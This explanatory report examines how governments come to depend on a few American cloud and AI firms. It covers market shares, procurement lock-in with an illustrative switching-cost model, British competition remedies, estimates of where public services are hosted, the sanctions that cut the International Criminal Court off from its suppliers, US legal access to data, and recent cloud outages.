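# Government dependence on Big Tech cloud and AI infrastructure

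## The argument that states depend on a few cloud and AI firms

Governments run more and more of their services on computers they do not own. Tax offices, hospitals and benefits agencies rent storage, processing power and software from cloud companies, and they have begun to rent artificial intelligence (AI) models too. The American firms Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead this market with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure and Google Cloud. Companies that run cloud computing on this scale are called hyperscalers.

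The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, argues that governments cannot end their dependence on large AI firms by switching suppliers, as they usually can when renting offices or vehicles. It calls the dependence structural because it comes from the shape of the market. A government that leaves one large firm ends up with another, or with a smaller company that itself relies on the large ones. AI Now made this argument about the AI industry in 2023 and extended it in 2024 to the states that fund the industry and buy from it.

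### What an agency owns and what it rents

An AI service depends on several layers of technology, together called the AI stack. Suppose a benefits agency puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about which payments people can claim.

The claimant sees only the application, which consists of a web page, instructions for the assistant, and a link to the agency's rules and case files. The agency or a contractor may own this layer. The agency also holds the claimants' records and is responsible for its decisions.

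A model generates each reply, and the agency usually has no copy of the model. It sends every question over the internet to the supplier's machines and pays for use. It could instead download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, but it would then need hardware to run it. The cloud software beneath the model stores the records, controls who may see them and moves data between programs. The agency rents this software, along with time on the servers in the data centre. The bottom layer is the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. The agency has no contract with either firm, but part of what it pays goes to both.

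The field calls the lower layers compute. In *Computational Power and AI* (September 2023), Vipra and West use the word for the chips, the software that makes them usable and the data-centre equipment that lets thousands of them work together. The word can also mean the amount of calculation a task needs. One company may supply several layers, which is called vertical integration. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs data centres and trains its Gemini models on those chips.

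### Scarce compute and the firms that hold it

Vipra and West start with how developers improve their models. Since about 2010 the field has relied on deep learning, which trains layered networks on very large amounts of data, and bigger networks have tended to perform better. The compute used to train AI models doubled about every 21 months before then, while from 2015 the compute used for the largest models doubled about every ten months. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably cost more than $100 million, including failed attempts. Vipra and West conclude that anyone who wants to compete in large models must keep building bigger ones than the current best.

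Very few companies can supply what advanced AI requires. When this argument was made, the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC alone manufactured the high-end chips of both Nvidia and its rival AMD. A new chip factory cost more than $20 billion. Of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, between 325 and 1,400 could house an AI supercomputer. CUDA, the software that programmers use to run Nvidia's chips, also made it harder to leave Nvidia, because a developer who switches to another make has to rework code and learn new tools. Even Microsoft listed the supply of GPUs as a business risk.

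Young AI companies therefore offered cloud providers equity and commercial rights in exchange for compute. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. In return, Vipra and West record, Azure became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and Microsoft gained the sole right to sell access to OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. In 2023, a public agency that wanted those models as part of a cloud contract had to contract with Microsoft. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made less restrictive deals. It sold Google a stake of about 10% for $300 million and named Google Cloud its preferred provider, then took an investment of up to $4 billion from Amazon in September 2023. Firms at different levels of the stack do not always share the same interests. Nvidia, for example, gave smaller cloud companies early access to its best chips, partly to keep the big three from growing too strong.

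The economist Cecilia Rikap, in a chapter of AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe’s AI Industrial Policy* (2024), reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. It is less clear whether such stakes amount to control. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined two of the partnerships in 2024 and took neither further. It dropped the case of Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's British turnover and the two companies' market share fell below the legal thresholds, so it never decided how much influence Amazon had. It found that Microsoft and the French developer Mistral remained distinct enterprises, which is evidence that a partnership does not always bring control. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who contributed to the same volume, blames the law, because merger tests measure current market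 shares and she is worried about control of the chips, compute and data that will matter later.

Market share figures help show how much of this still holds for the cloud layer. Vipra and West gave the shares for the first quarter of 2023. Later figures from the market analysts at Synergy Research Group appear in the group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) and in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), an article for the trade publication CRN.

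| Share of world cloud infrastructure market | Q1 2023 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 32% | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 23% | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| The three together | 65% | 63% | 61% |

Amazon seems to have lost market share to Google, while the combined share has barely changed. The first column may not be exactly comparable with the others, because a footnote to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* announces a change in method that seems to concern Microsoft. The shares also cover all customers, so they don't directly measure what governments buy.

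Customers spent $68 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2023 and $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The three firms held 61% of the market in both quarters, so their combined quarterly revenue from it rose from about $41 billion to about $102 billion.

The list of suppliers has grown slightly. Haranas reports that SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now has 3% of the market, and that Anthropic and the GPU-rental firm CoreWeave have 2% each. In 2023 Anthropic was a start-up that traded equity for compute; three years later it is one of the ten largest sellers of cloud services. This suggests that AI developers are not merely clients of the hyperscalers, although one cannot tell from a firm's revenue share whose data centres it uses. All three newcomers are American, so they offer little to a government that worries about relying on American suppliers.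 Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

The recent evidence on scarcity is thinner. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicts that demand for AWS's AI services will outpace capacity through 2027, according to the headline of a CRN report linked in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). This is one supplier's forecast about its own business, but it is consistent with a market that grew by 55% in a year, and the figures show no sign of oversupply.

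The premise about scale supports a claim about who can lead in AI better than it supports a claim about who can use it. Building the best model in the world has taken ever more compute, but reaching any fixed level of ability has taken less and less. Vipra and West themselves cite an OpenAI estimate that by 2020 better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a 2012 model by a factor of 44, compared with a factor of 11 from hardware progress at its usual pace. A state that wants to train a leading model therefore faces rising costs, while a benefits agency that wants adequate answers about housing payments is in a much easier position and has also gained from the spread of capable open-weight models since 2023.

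### From the industry to the state

*Computational Power and AI* is mainly a study of industry concentration, and most of its remedies belong to competition law. Governments appear in it chiefly as funders and regulators, but two of its observations anticipate the later argument that states depend on a few firms. The first is that organisations building AI tools for a particular purpose will rely on models hosted by others, usually through a contract with a major cloud provider. Most public agencies fit this description. The second is Vipra and West's warning that subsidies can strengthen the leading firms even when the money moves some of their factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $52.7 billion for the US semiconductor industry, and TSMC, already the dominant manufacturer, planned a $40 billion plant in Arizona after it passed.

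AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)*, a collection of essays from March 2024, extends that warning to AI industrial policy in general, meaning the spending, investment and regulation governments use to try to shape a national AI industry. Amba Kak, who wrote the executive summary, argues that private firms hold so much of the expertise and equipment that profits will almost inevitably flow back to them, even from projects meant as public infrastructure. By this reasoning, a ministry that rents computing time for its researchers pays a cloud company. If it builds its own centre instead, it has to buy GPUs, which even fewer companies sell.

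Kak's examples vary in strength. The US National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give academics access to compute, brought companies into a public programme by inviting them to donate resources alongside government supercomputers in its pilot. The British example is weaker because it does not show that public money went to Microsoft, only that the government was investing close to $1.5 billion in compute while Microsoft pledged nearly double that for AI infrastructure in the country. As a partial exception, Kak reports that India and Japan set up their own AI computing facilities to avoid depending on AWS or Azure. India's was tiny compared with the capacity of the large technology companies, but start-ups wanted it because it was cheap and demand far exceeded supply.

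The AI Now Institute uses the economist Daniela Gabor's idea of the de-risking state to explain why governments accept such bargains. A de-risking state takes on the risks that deter private investors from building something it wants. It might promise to buy a fixed amount of computing time from a new data centre for ten years. The government would then pay for idle machines if other customers stayed away, while the owner would keep the profit if they came. Susannah Glickman, a contributor to the collection, finds an early version in the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, which lowered the risk for venture capitalists and let them help decide which companies received state funds. Jyoti Panday and Mila T Samdub describe a later version in India, where the state built shared software and data platforms and private firms developed a lucrative market on top of them.

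The de-risking argument concerns who bears losses, and does not by itself show that states depend on these firms. A state could carry the risk for a small domestic company just as well as for Microsoft. The guarantee may also be worth its price if it produces a data centre that taxpayers would never have funded alone. The argument supports AI Now's thesis only when combined with the earlier point that the firms able to take up the offer are mostly those that already dominate. This is also why the 2024 publications recommend that governments attach conditions to their money, including on labour standards, climate and public accountability.

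A government might hope to escape this dependence by backing a national champion, a domestic company large enough to rival the American firms. Frederike Kaltheuner, Leevi Saari, Kak and West examine this option in the introduction to the European volume, using a sample of prominent AI companies in the EU. Some of their findings count against the thesis. European start-ups drew on more varied funding than American ones, including local billionaires, national development banks and established industrial firms. Some avoided relying on a single hyperscaler by combining public supercomputers, several clouds and smaller providers, though most of these alternatives still ran on Nvidia chips.

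The variety narrowed as companies grew. The AI Now Institute paper argues that European developers have to use the hyperscalers' platforms to reach customers around the world and serve a model to all of them at once. Mistral partnered with Microsoft, and the Finnish company Silo AI offered its Viking models on Google Cloud. Rikap adds that public supercomputers do not change this, since a start-up may train its model on a European machine and then sell it on an American cloud, where the buyers are. Even Meta, which trains its models in-house, offers them through Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

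These deals are documented, but the claim that every European developer becomes tied to the hyperscalers as it grows is inferred from a few well-known companies. Selling through a platform is also a weaker tie than depending on its owner for capital or compute. Neither Kak's summary nor the introduction to the European volume gives the share of public AI spending that ends up with the dominant firms. Their claim that public money flows to these firms is plausible for any purchase of cloud time or GPUs, but the amount is unknown.

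AI Now has no single position on how governments should respond. Both of its 2024 publications are collections, and contributors to the European one disagree about what Europe should fund. Rikap thinks a European champion is unrealistic and also undesirable, because she objects to private monopolies over knowledge whatever their nationality. She wants a public cloud under a new European institution. Francesca Bria wants Europe to build its own stack, from chips to digital identity systems, with grants and equity investment that would draw in European companies.

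Francesco Bonfiglio, who ran the European cloud project Gaia-X, denies that European providers lack the capacity to compete, although by his figures their share of the cloud market fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020. He argues that most public bodies and businesses do not need the near-unlimited scale that hyperscalers sell, and that a federation of European providers could replace much of the basic infrastructure. He concedes that the software platforms that run on it would be harder to match. If he is right, at least the dependence on basic infrastructure is a matter of organisation and trust, and a government could end it. One of the opening questions in the AI Now Institute volume is whether Europe's dependence is structural or can be reversed.

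## How a government becomes locked in to a cloud supplier

An agency is locked in to a cloud supplier when the cost of switching outweighs the benefit, even if its contract allows it to leave. That cost builds up over years, mostly through decisions that looked sensible when the agency made them. The benefits agency with the website assistant is again a useful example.

### Cheap entry

In the United States, a federal agency could have started using AI almost for free. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, began signing "OneGov" agreements with technology firms. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, a whole agency could get OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents or xAI's Grok for 42 cents. Microsoft's *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025) promised up to 12 months of its Copilot assistant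 at no cost to users who already held its G5 licence. Amazon's agreement, which GSA (2025) announced that August, offered savings of up to $1 billion on cloud services, modernisation and training until the end of 2028.

GSA said this was because agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. The first ChatGPT and Claude offers expired on 30 September 2026. GSA announced that OpenAI's new deal runs for 27 months and gives agencies half-price usage with no minimum spend. In late November, GSA's *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI) listed a 40% discount on Claude until January 2029. Gemini still cost 47 cents, but only until February 2027.

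Agencies that adopted ChatGPT or Claude for a symbolic fee now pay by the token, a fragment of text that suppliers use to measure a model's use. Under OpenAI's terms, agencies are free to stop, but the discount does not cap the bill, and GSA warns that usage costs can grow quickly.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, expects habit to tie agencies to a supplier more than any contract term. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she argues that staff who have arranged months of work around one assistant will resist switching, which will weaken their agencies' bargaining power. Federal purchasing rules already include a warning against opening bids below cost. Her prediction is still a forecast for the AI deals, but an earlier Microsoft offer went much as she describes.

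In 2021, after Russian hackers entered federal networks in the SolarWinds attack, the White House asked technology firms for help. Microsoft offered agencies up to a year of free security upgrades and sent consultants to install them. The upgrades belonged to the G5 licence, which Microsoft had tried for years to sell to agencies with little success. It cost nearly 60% more than the G3 licence many staff then had. Former salespeople told ProPublica they knew that customers were unlikely to undo the installation after the trial, and the Defense Department and many civilian agencies then began to pay. Salespeople also advised agencies to drop rival security products as redundant, which left them with fewer alternatives already in place.

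The consultants may have mattered as much as the price. Microsoft had already offered a single auditing tool free for a year, and take-up was lower than it had hoped. Steve Faehl, who leads security for the company's federal business, says Microsoft was meeting an urgent government request, that agencies remained free to use other vendors, and that one bundle closes security gaps left by a patchwork of products. Agencies did need better protection, so the offer could have both improved their security and tied them to Microsoft.

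*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that suppliers had introduced AI to some agencies that had no specific requirement for it. An agency that acquires AI without having decided what it needs will struggle to compare its supplier with a rival when the contract comes up for renewal.

### Building, training and security approval

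Once the benefits agency has chosen a cloud, its engineers could store claimants' records in an open-source database that runs on any cloud, but they would then have to install updates, make backups and plan for failures themselves. The supplier's own database service does most of that work for them. Suppliers' best argument for proprietary services is that they save labour from the first day. But the service has its own commands and its own way of controlling access, and the engineers write the agency's programs to fit. This creates extra work only if the agency leaves the supplier, because it then has to rewrite and retest those programs.

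The *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) inquiry into the British market, concluded that differences in features and interfaces make it hard for customers to compare, replace or combine services from different clouds. Staff skills also transfer poorly between clouds. Suppliers help to create those skills. Part of Amazon's OneGov credit pays for AWS training and certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Inks $1B OneGov Agreement With AWS to Boost IT, AI*. Vipra and West explain that a company that has already spent heavily on chips and data centres has a strong incentive to keep customers on them.

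Security approval is another barrier to switching suppliers. US agencies may use only cloud providers that hold, or are seeking, authorisation from a federal programme called FedRAMP. GSA advises agencies to reuse approvals that other agencies have already granted, which saves money but favours suppliers already in government. ProPublica found that Microsoft spent five years seeking approval for one major product. Few small rivals could afford to wait that long. Former employees say the programme has become little more than a rubber stamp since deep staff cuts. If they are right, newcomers can win approval more easily, but agencies can rely on it less as evidence that a product is safe. GSA disputes that description and says oversight is stronger.

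### How much a locked-in agency can be made to pay

A simple model with invented figures shows what these costs are worth to a supplier. Let P be the agency's yearly bill, R the price a rival would charge for the same service, S the one-off cost of switching and T the length of the contract in years. Staying costs PT over the contract, while leaving costs RT + S. On price alone, the agency therefore stays while

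P − R < S/T.

Suppose a rival supplier would charge an agency £8.5 million a year for three years, and switching would cost £6 million. Switching adds £2 million a year over the contract, so the current supplier can charge up to £10.5 million a year before the agency would save money by leaving.

Suppose also that the £6 million consists of £3.5 million for rewriting and testing programs, £1.2 million for retraining staff and running two systems during the move, £1 million for new security approval and £0.3 million in fees for transferring data out. The rival's price includes £0.5 million a year in extra charges for Microsoft software. The table shows how much different changes would lower the ceiling.

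| Illustrative change | Highest yearly bill before leaving pays |
|---|---|
| None | £10.5m |
| No data-transfer fees | £10.4m |
| The rival no longer pays extra for Microsoft software | £10.0m |
| AI coding tools halve the cost of rewriting and testing | £9.9m |

The agency can spread a one-off cost over the whole contract, but a yearly surcharge on the rival raises the ceiling by its full amount. A longer contract lowers the ceiling because it spreads the one-off cost over more years. If the rival held its price for six years, the ceiling would fall to £9.5 million, but the agency would be committed to the rival for longer.

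The model gives an upper limit on what suppliers can charge, and they may charge less. A supplier that expects to earn more later can also afford a large discount at the start, so an agency that negotiates the price of the whole period before it builds anything may recover part of the later mark-up. The British evidence suggests that some mark-up exists. The CMA found that Microsoft and AWS have earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and that fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. Satisfied customers also stay, so low switching alone is weak evidence, but the CMA also found that many customers thought the cost of moving or of using several clouds outweighed the benefit. As an illustration, it calculated that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

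The CMA cleared two common contract terms, committed-spend agreements and free cloud credits. In a committed-spend agreement, a customer promises to spend a certain amount in return for a discount. Both AWS and Microsoft offer such discounts to public bodies. Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained* recounts that the communications regulator Ofcom had worried that these agreements encourage customers to back a single provider. The CMA decided that rivals can compete against the agreements profitably and that, in their current form, they do not harm competition. It cleared free credits for now, but warned that this could change if their value grew.

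The commitment may still make leaving more expensive for an individual agency. If the agency left with £2 million of promised spending unused, its switching cost would rise to £8 million and the ceiling to about £11.2 million. That extra cost disappears when the agreement ends, so an agency has good reason to invite rival bids then.

The inquiry was much more critical of Microsoft's software licences. Many organisations depend on Windows Server and the SQL Server database. For some of these products, AWS and Google can pay Microsoft more than Microsoft charges some customers of its own cloud, Azure, and they pass on at least part of the cost. Customers usually cannot use licences they already own on either rival's cloud. A public body that relies on Microsoft software may therefore find Azure cheaper even if a rival runs its data centres just as efficiently.

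### What AI adds

An agency that wants a language model may be able to buy one through its existing cloud account. AI Now gives the example of Amazon Bedrock, which offers AWS customers models from several developers. OpenAI's OneGov deal is also available through cloud marketplaces. Buying this way saves the agency from setting up a separate supplier and makes it easier to switch between models in the same catalogue. It also gives the agency another reason to stay with the cloud firm, which now supplies its model as well as its storage.

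Suppose the benefits agency then adds an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps. The agent reads a claim, checks it against the rules and drafts a decision letter. Staff have to connect it to the case files, limit what it may change and test its drafts on old claims. They have to repeat the tests if they change the model, and may also have to rebuild the connections and permissions if they change the cloud. An extra £1 million of such work would raise the ceiling in the example from £10.5 million to about £10.8 million.

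AI may also make it cheaper to leave. AWS and Microsoft have begun to support shared protocols for connecting agents to other software, and the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) expects coding agents to cut the engineering work of switching "at least to a degree". The table suggests that this reduction in work could matter more than any cut in transfer fees, because rewriting software is usually a much larger job than copying data. In 2025 the inquiry found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, but expected that role to grow. How far AI will tighten lock-in is still uncertain.

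### Remedies

Regulators have made the most progress on transfer fees. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, sets rules for switching between clouds and, as adopted in 2023, bans switching charges from January 2027. In line with the Act, Microsoft stopped charging customers more than cost to move data between clouds they use side by side, and AWS published a register of the formats in which customers can export their data.

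The British inquiry had recommended that the CMA give priority to investigating whether AWS and Microsoft should have "strategic market status" in cloud services, a designation that allows the regulator to impose binding rules on a firm. The inquiry group called this the only effective remedy for all the harms it had found. In March 2026 the CMA's board accepted voluntary commitments instead. Both firms agreed to waive transfer fees for at least 180 days when a customer switches, even if the customer moves only one service. They also agreed to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds in regular use, and to write these promises into British contracts.

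In the example, free switching takes only £0.1 million off the yearly ceiling. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call abolishing such fees "benignly unproductive" and urge lawmakers to tackle the suppliers' product bundles. Their judgment understates the benefit to some customers. An agency with a huge archive and a small computing bill pays a lot to move its data. An agency that uses two clouds every day pays transfer fees every month, and the at-cost rule lowers them.

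Kip Meek, who used to chair the inquiry, told The Stack that the voluntary route was sensible and pragmatic. It also brought results within months. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October 2026 both firms had dropped the switching fees and begun linking their data centres directly to rivals'. The CMA still wanted the firms to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems from one cloud to another. These problems account for more of the cost of leaving than the fees did. The CMA plans another review in spring 2027 and may still open a full cloud investigation.

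The commitments brought no material progress on Microsoft's licences, so the board opened a separate investigation into the company's business software. In the example, ending the surcharge would lower the ceiling five times as much as ending transfer fees. *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, estimates the annual cost to the public sector at £60 million. The CMA has proposed to designate Microsoft, which says its products are open and work with other firms' products. Its *Proposed decision* (CMA, 2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling.

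AI Now would go further than either regulator. It proposes separating cloud businesses from chip design and model development, requiring interoperability, and banning cloud firms from discriminating against customers and competitors. Interoperability would address the £3.5 million rewriting cost in the example if common standards covered the services the agency had built on. A non-discrimination duty would affect the rival's price, much as a licensing remedy would.

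Separating cloud suppliers from their AI laboratories and chip businesses would be less help to an agency that is already locked in, because its programs would still depend on the same database. It might help later customers by giving smaller clouds access to models and chips on equal terms. The effect on chips is hard to predict. Google's chips are an alternative to Nvidia's, and an independent owner might sell them more widely or might struggle without Google's guaranteed demand.

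Suppliers object that reducing this dependence could sacrifice the lower costs and better security that, they argue, come with their scale and explain their dominance (The Next Web, *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud*, 2026). The CMA also found that larger providers have lower average costs, and customers asked it to preserve the innovative products they value. Using several clouds is also expensive because staff must learn each one, and data takes time to travel between them.

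An agency can use the same reasoning to decide whether to avoid proprietary services. If avoiding them would cost the benefits agency an extra £0.5 million a year in staff time and halve its switching cost to £3 million, the ceiling on its supplier's price would fall from £10.5 million to £9.5 million. After the extra staff cost, the agency would save money only if its supplier would otherwise have charged more than £10 million.

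## How dependent governments are, and the power this gives others

### Where public services run

Ministries rarely publish the name of the company that hosts a service, so researchers have to infer it. The widest attempt so far, *Technology dependence from scale economies* (Lehdonvirta, Kilpi and Kässi, 2026), covers 23,876 public sector digital services in 158 countries and estimates the share of each country's services that runs on American clouds.

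| Country | Size and income | Estimated share on US cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | small, rich | 81% |
| Singapore | small, rich | 76% |
| United Kingdom | large, rich | 51% |
| Japan | large, rich | 49% |
| Italy | large, rich | 26% |
| Argentina | large, middle-income | 3% |
| South Korea | large, rich | 1% |
| China | large, middle-income | 0% |

Many lower-income countries also host none of their services on American clouds.

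*Detecting digital dependence*, an earlier master's thesis by one of the three (Kilpi, 2025), gives an idea of how reliable such estimates can be. Kilpi used freedom-of-information requests to find out who hosted government websites in the UK, Finland and the Philippines, and added a few sites known to use Chinese clouds. He then collected public records on each site, including the servers that handle its traffic and email, the issuer of its security certificate and the owner of its network addresses. A statistical model trained on 269 sites used these records to sort the sites into large American clouds, large Chinese clouds and everything else, and was correct about 81% of the time. Errors of that size would make the gap between Argentina and South Korea meaningless, though they would not close the one between Singapore and Argentina.

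According to the replies, 77% of the British sites were on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, while the later study found 51%. The two figures are hard to compare because Kilpi asked only about central government, and his figure covers only the 61 sites for which he got a complete answer.

### Why small rich countries depend most

Lehdonvirta and colleagues explain the pattern with a "scale-or-labour" model. A government that does not want an American cloud can use a domestic one, which is difficult for a small country, or it can do without a modern cloud and have its own staff run ordinary servers, which is difficult for a rich country.

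Suppose, using invented figures, that a competitive cloud platform costs £1 billion a year to develop, however many customers it has. That would add a tenth to the computing bill of a country whose public bodies spend £10 billion a year, but it would be five times the whole bill of a country that spends £200 million. Suppose also that running ordinary servers by hand takes 200 extra staff. They would cost £2 million a year where an administrator earns £10,000, and £16 million where one earns £80,000. Small rich countries such as Bahrain and Singapore face both problems, because they have few public bodies to share the development cost and must pay high wages.

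Kilpi's replies fit the labour part of the model. Philippine departments themselves ran 62% of the systems they disclosed, while none of the British sites was self-hosted.

The model is less informative about large rich countries because it allows two outcomes. They can afford to build a domestic industry, as South Korea did, but they can also accept dependence, as the UK has. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, Lehdonvirta had already said that Britain could build a cloud jointly with countries such as France and Germany, or use the American firms and manage the dependence politically.

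The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who coined the term "weaponised interdependence" in 2019, offer a rival explanation. They argue that a state which controls the hubs of a network, such as the main banks in a payment system, can spy on the traffic or shut others out. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that this theory does not explain why some governments rely on American clouds more than others do. *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world*, an earlier paper by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, also concluded that economic forces and countries' own strategic interests shape their ties to American and Chinese clouds more than great-power rivalry does.

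That result concerns how dependence arises. Even if a country chose an American cloud only because it was cheap, the US government could later use the connection against it. For small rich countries, the study supports AI Now's claim that dependence is structural, because a ministry cannot change its country's size or wages. South Korea is evidence that the claim does not hold everywhere, at least for cloud hosting.

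### What Britain spends

Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet?* gives a much higher figure for the UK, based on invoice data from the procurement analysts Tussell. In the financial year 2023/24, 95% of more than 1,100 public bodies spent money on hyperscale cloud. The share rises to 99% if software that runs on such clouds is included.

The 95% is a share of organisations, and the 51% is a share of services. A council that runs one of its 20 services on Azure and the rest on its own machines counts fully towards the 95%, but only that one service counts towards the 51%. Neither percentage reflects how much a service matters, so a page of library opening hours can count as much as the system that pays pensions. Computer Weekly also treats Oracle and IBM as hyperscalers.

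Computer Weekly also reports that £9.9 billion went on hyperscale cloud that year, "either directly or via cloud resellers", but some of that money may have paid for consultancy. The sum is part of the £17.7 billion that the public sector paid to its 150 largest technology suppliers, and Tussell's *Tech Titans Webinar 2025* (2025) explains that the ranking uses each corporate group's direct public sector revenue. Of the hyperscale providers, only AWS appears in the data under its own name. The rest of the £9.9 billion went to about 30 resellers such as Capgemini and Softcat, many of which also sell consultancy, and the invoices do not separate it from cloud services.

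*Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025), a government blog post, gives a far lower figure for public spending on cloud, at more than £1 billion a year. The five biggest spenders identified by Computer Weekly, led by the Ministry of Defence and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), account for £3.9 billion. Definitions of cloud vary, but a gap this wide suggests that much of the £9.9 billion paid for something other than cloud, so that figure is best read as the income of firms that sell hyperscale cloud.

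How much a government spends on a company is a poor measure of the company's power over it. The Economist's *America Inc has a tight grip on allied governments* (2026) points out that American companies receive a small share of allied governments' budgets but are still hard to replace.

### Cutting off a service

The best-known cut-off happened at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries war crimes and genocide. The United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and he soon lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said that year that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection, and that it had never suspended services to the court itself. Who made the final decision is therefore disputed, but in both accounts Khan lost the use of an American service in the Netherlands after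 an American order against him.

US pressure on the International Criminal Court grew in 2026. By July the US had sanctioned Khan, the court's prosecutor, and a dozen other staff, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that it would also sanction organisations that work with the court, according to Quell (2026), in *UK watchdog upholds ICC prosecutor Khan's suspension*. The court's deputy prosecutor said in September that it had spent a year overhauling its systems to prepare, according to Reuters (2026), in *ICC deputy prosecutor says court insulated against US sanctions, FT reports*. The court replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package, found workarounds for banking and health insurance, and paid staff months in advance.

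Suppliers began to leave the International Criminal Court before the US had sanctioned the court as a whole. The Russian newspaper Ведомости reported on 24 September 2026 that Microsoft had stopped working with the court because of American restrictions (*Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США*). ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had already given up its contracts for fear of sanctions, according to the Russian trade publication CNews (*Америка бьет по Европе*, 2026). The ProcoliX case matters more for governments that plan to switch to local suppliers, because it shows that American pressure can reach European companies too.

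The US sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court on 9 October. The same day, the US Treasury issued a licence with no end date that lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, according to a report in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* relayed by the Russian state news agency 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). The US government could therefore have cut the court off from American software but chose not to. It could presumably withdraw the licence, so the court's access to any American software it still uses depends on the US government.

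The scholar Benjamin Thorne, interviewed in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), suggests that the US administration may see the court as "an institutional pilot". So far that is speculation. There is no sign that Washington has tried to cut off an ally's tax or benefits system, and doing so would hurt American suppliers far more than losing one court as a customer.

A supplier can also withdraw services under its own rules, even from a government on good terms with Washington. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

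States can restrict AI models as well. Christine Knackfuss-Nikolic, chief sovereignty officer at the German IT firm T-Systems, says limits on exporting some AI models are one reason European governments worry about dependence. In *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 relays her remarks from a Reuters report. T-Systems has a commercial interest in selling services to governments with this worry, and her example does not show that a public body lost a model it was already using.

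The effect of a limit on access to an AI model would depend on how an agency gets the model. If a benefits agency's assistant sends questions to a model on the supplier's machines, the assistant stops working when the supplier closes the account. If the agency has downloaded an open-weight model, the assistant keeps working, but the agency may not get the next version.

### Legal access to data

In 2013 American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused and won in an appeals court. Congress then passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in 2018, which lets US law enforcement compel American technology companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The Act applies to any data these companies control, including a British agency's data in a London data centre.

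Another Computer Weekly investigation, *Data dive*, traced the email and cloud connections of 19 British government departments and 10 councils. It concluded that 28 of the 29 were exposed to American jurisdiction. US agencies could in theory obtain a secret warrant for this data without the British authorities finding out. The British cloud company Civo, quoted by the House of Lords Library, adds that the Act does not require suppliers to tell their customers about a request. Civo competes with the American firms, so it has an interest in raising this concern, but secrecy does make the risk hard to measure, because requests could be made without becoming publicly known.

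In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, to guarantee under oath that French public data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened.

*European Cloud Adoption for National Security*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that people often overstate the danger from the US CLOUD Act and that dependence itself deserves more concern. There is a good case for this view. American investigators need legal authority for each demand, and if an agency encrypts its archive and keeps the keys, the supplier has nothing readable to hand over. Encryption protects an AI service less, because a model normally has to work on readable text. When a benefits agency sends a claimant's question to a hosted model, the supplier's machines process it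 unencrypted.

### Failures that spread

On 20 October 2025 a fault at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world, including HMRC's website in Britain. Amazon traced the failure to an automated system that had left a database's internet address record empty, so programs could not find the database and other AWS services that relied on it failed. Nine days later a faulty configuration change at Microsoft caused an Azure outage, and the Scottish Parliament postponed votes because of problems with its electronic voting system.

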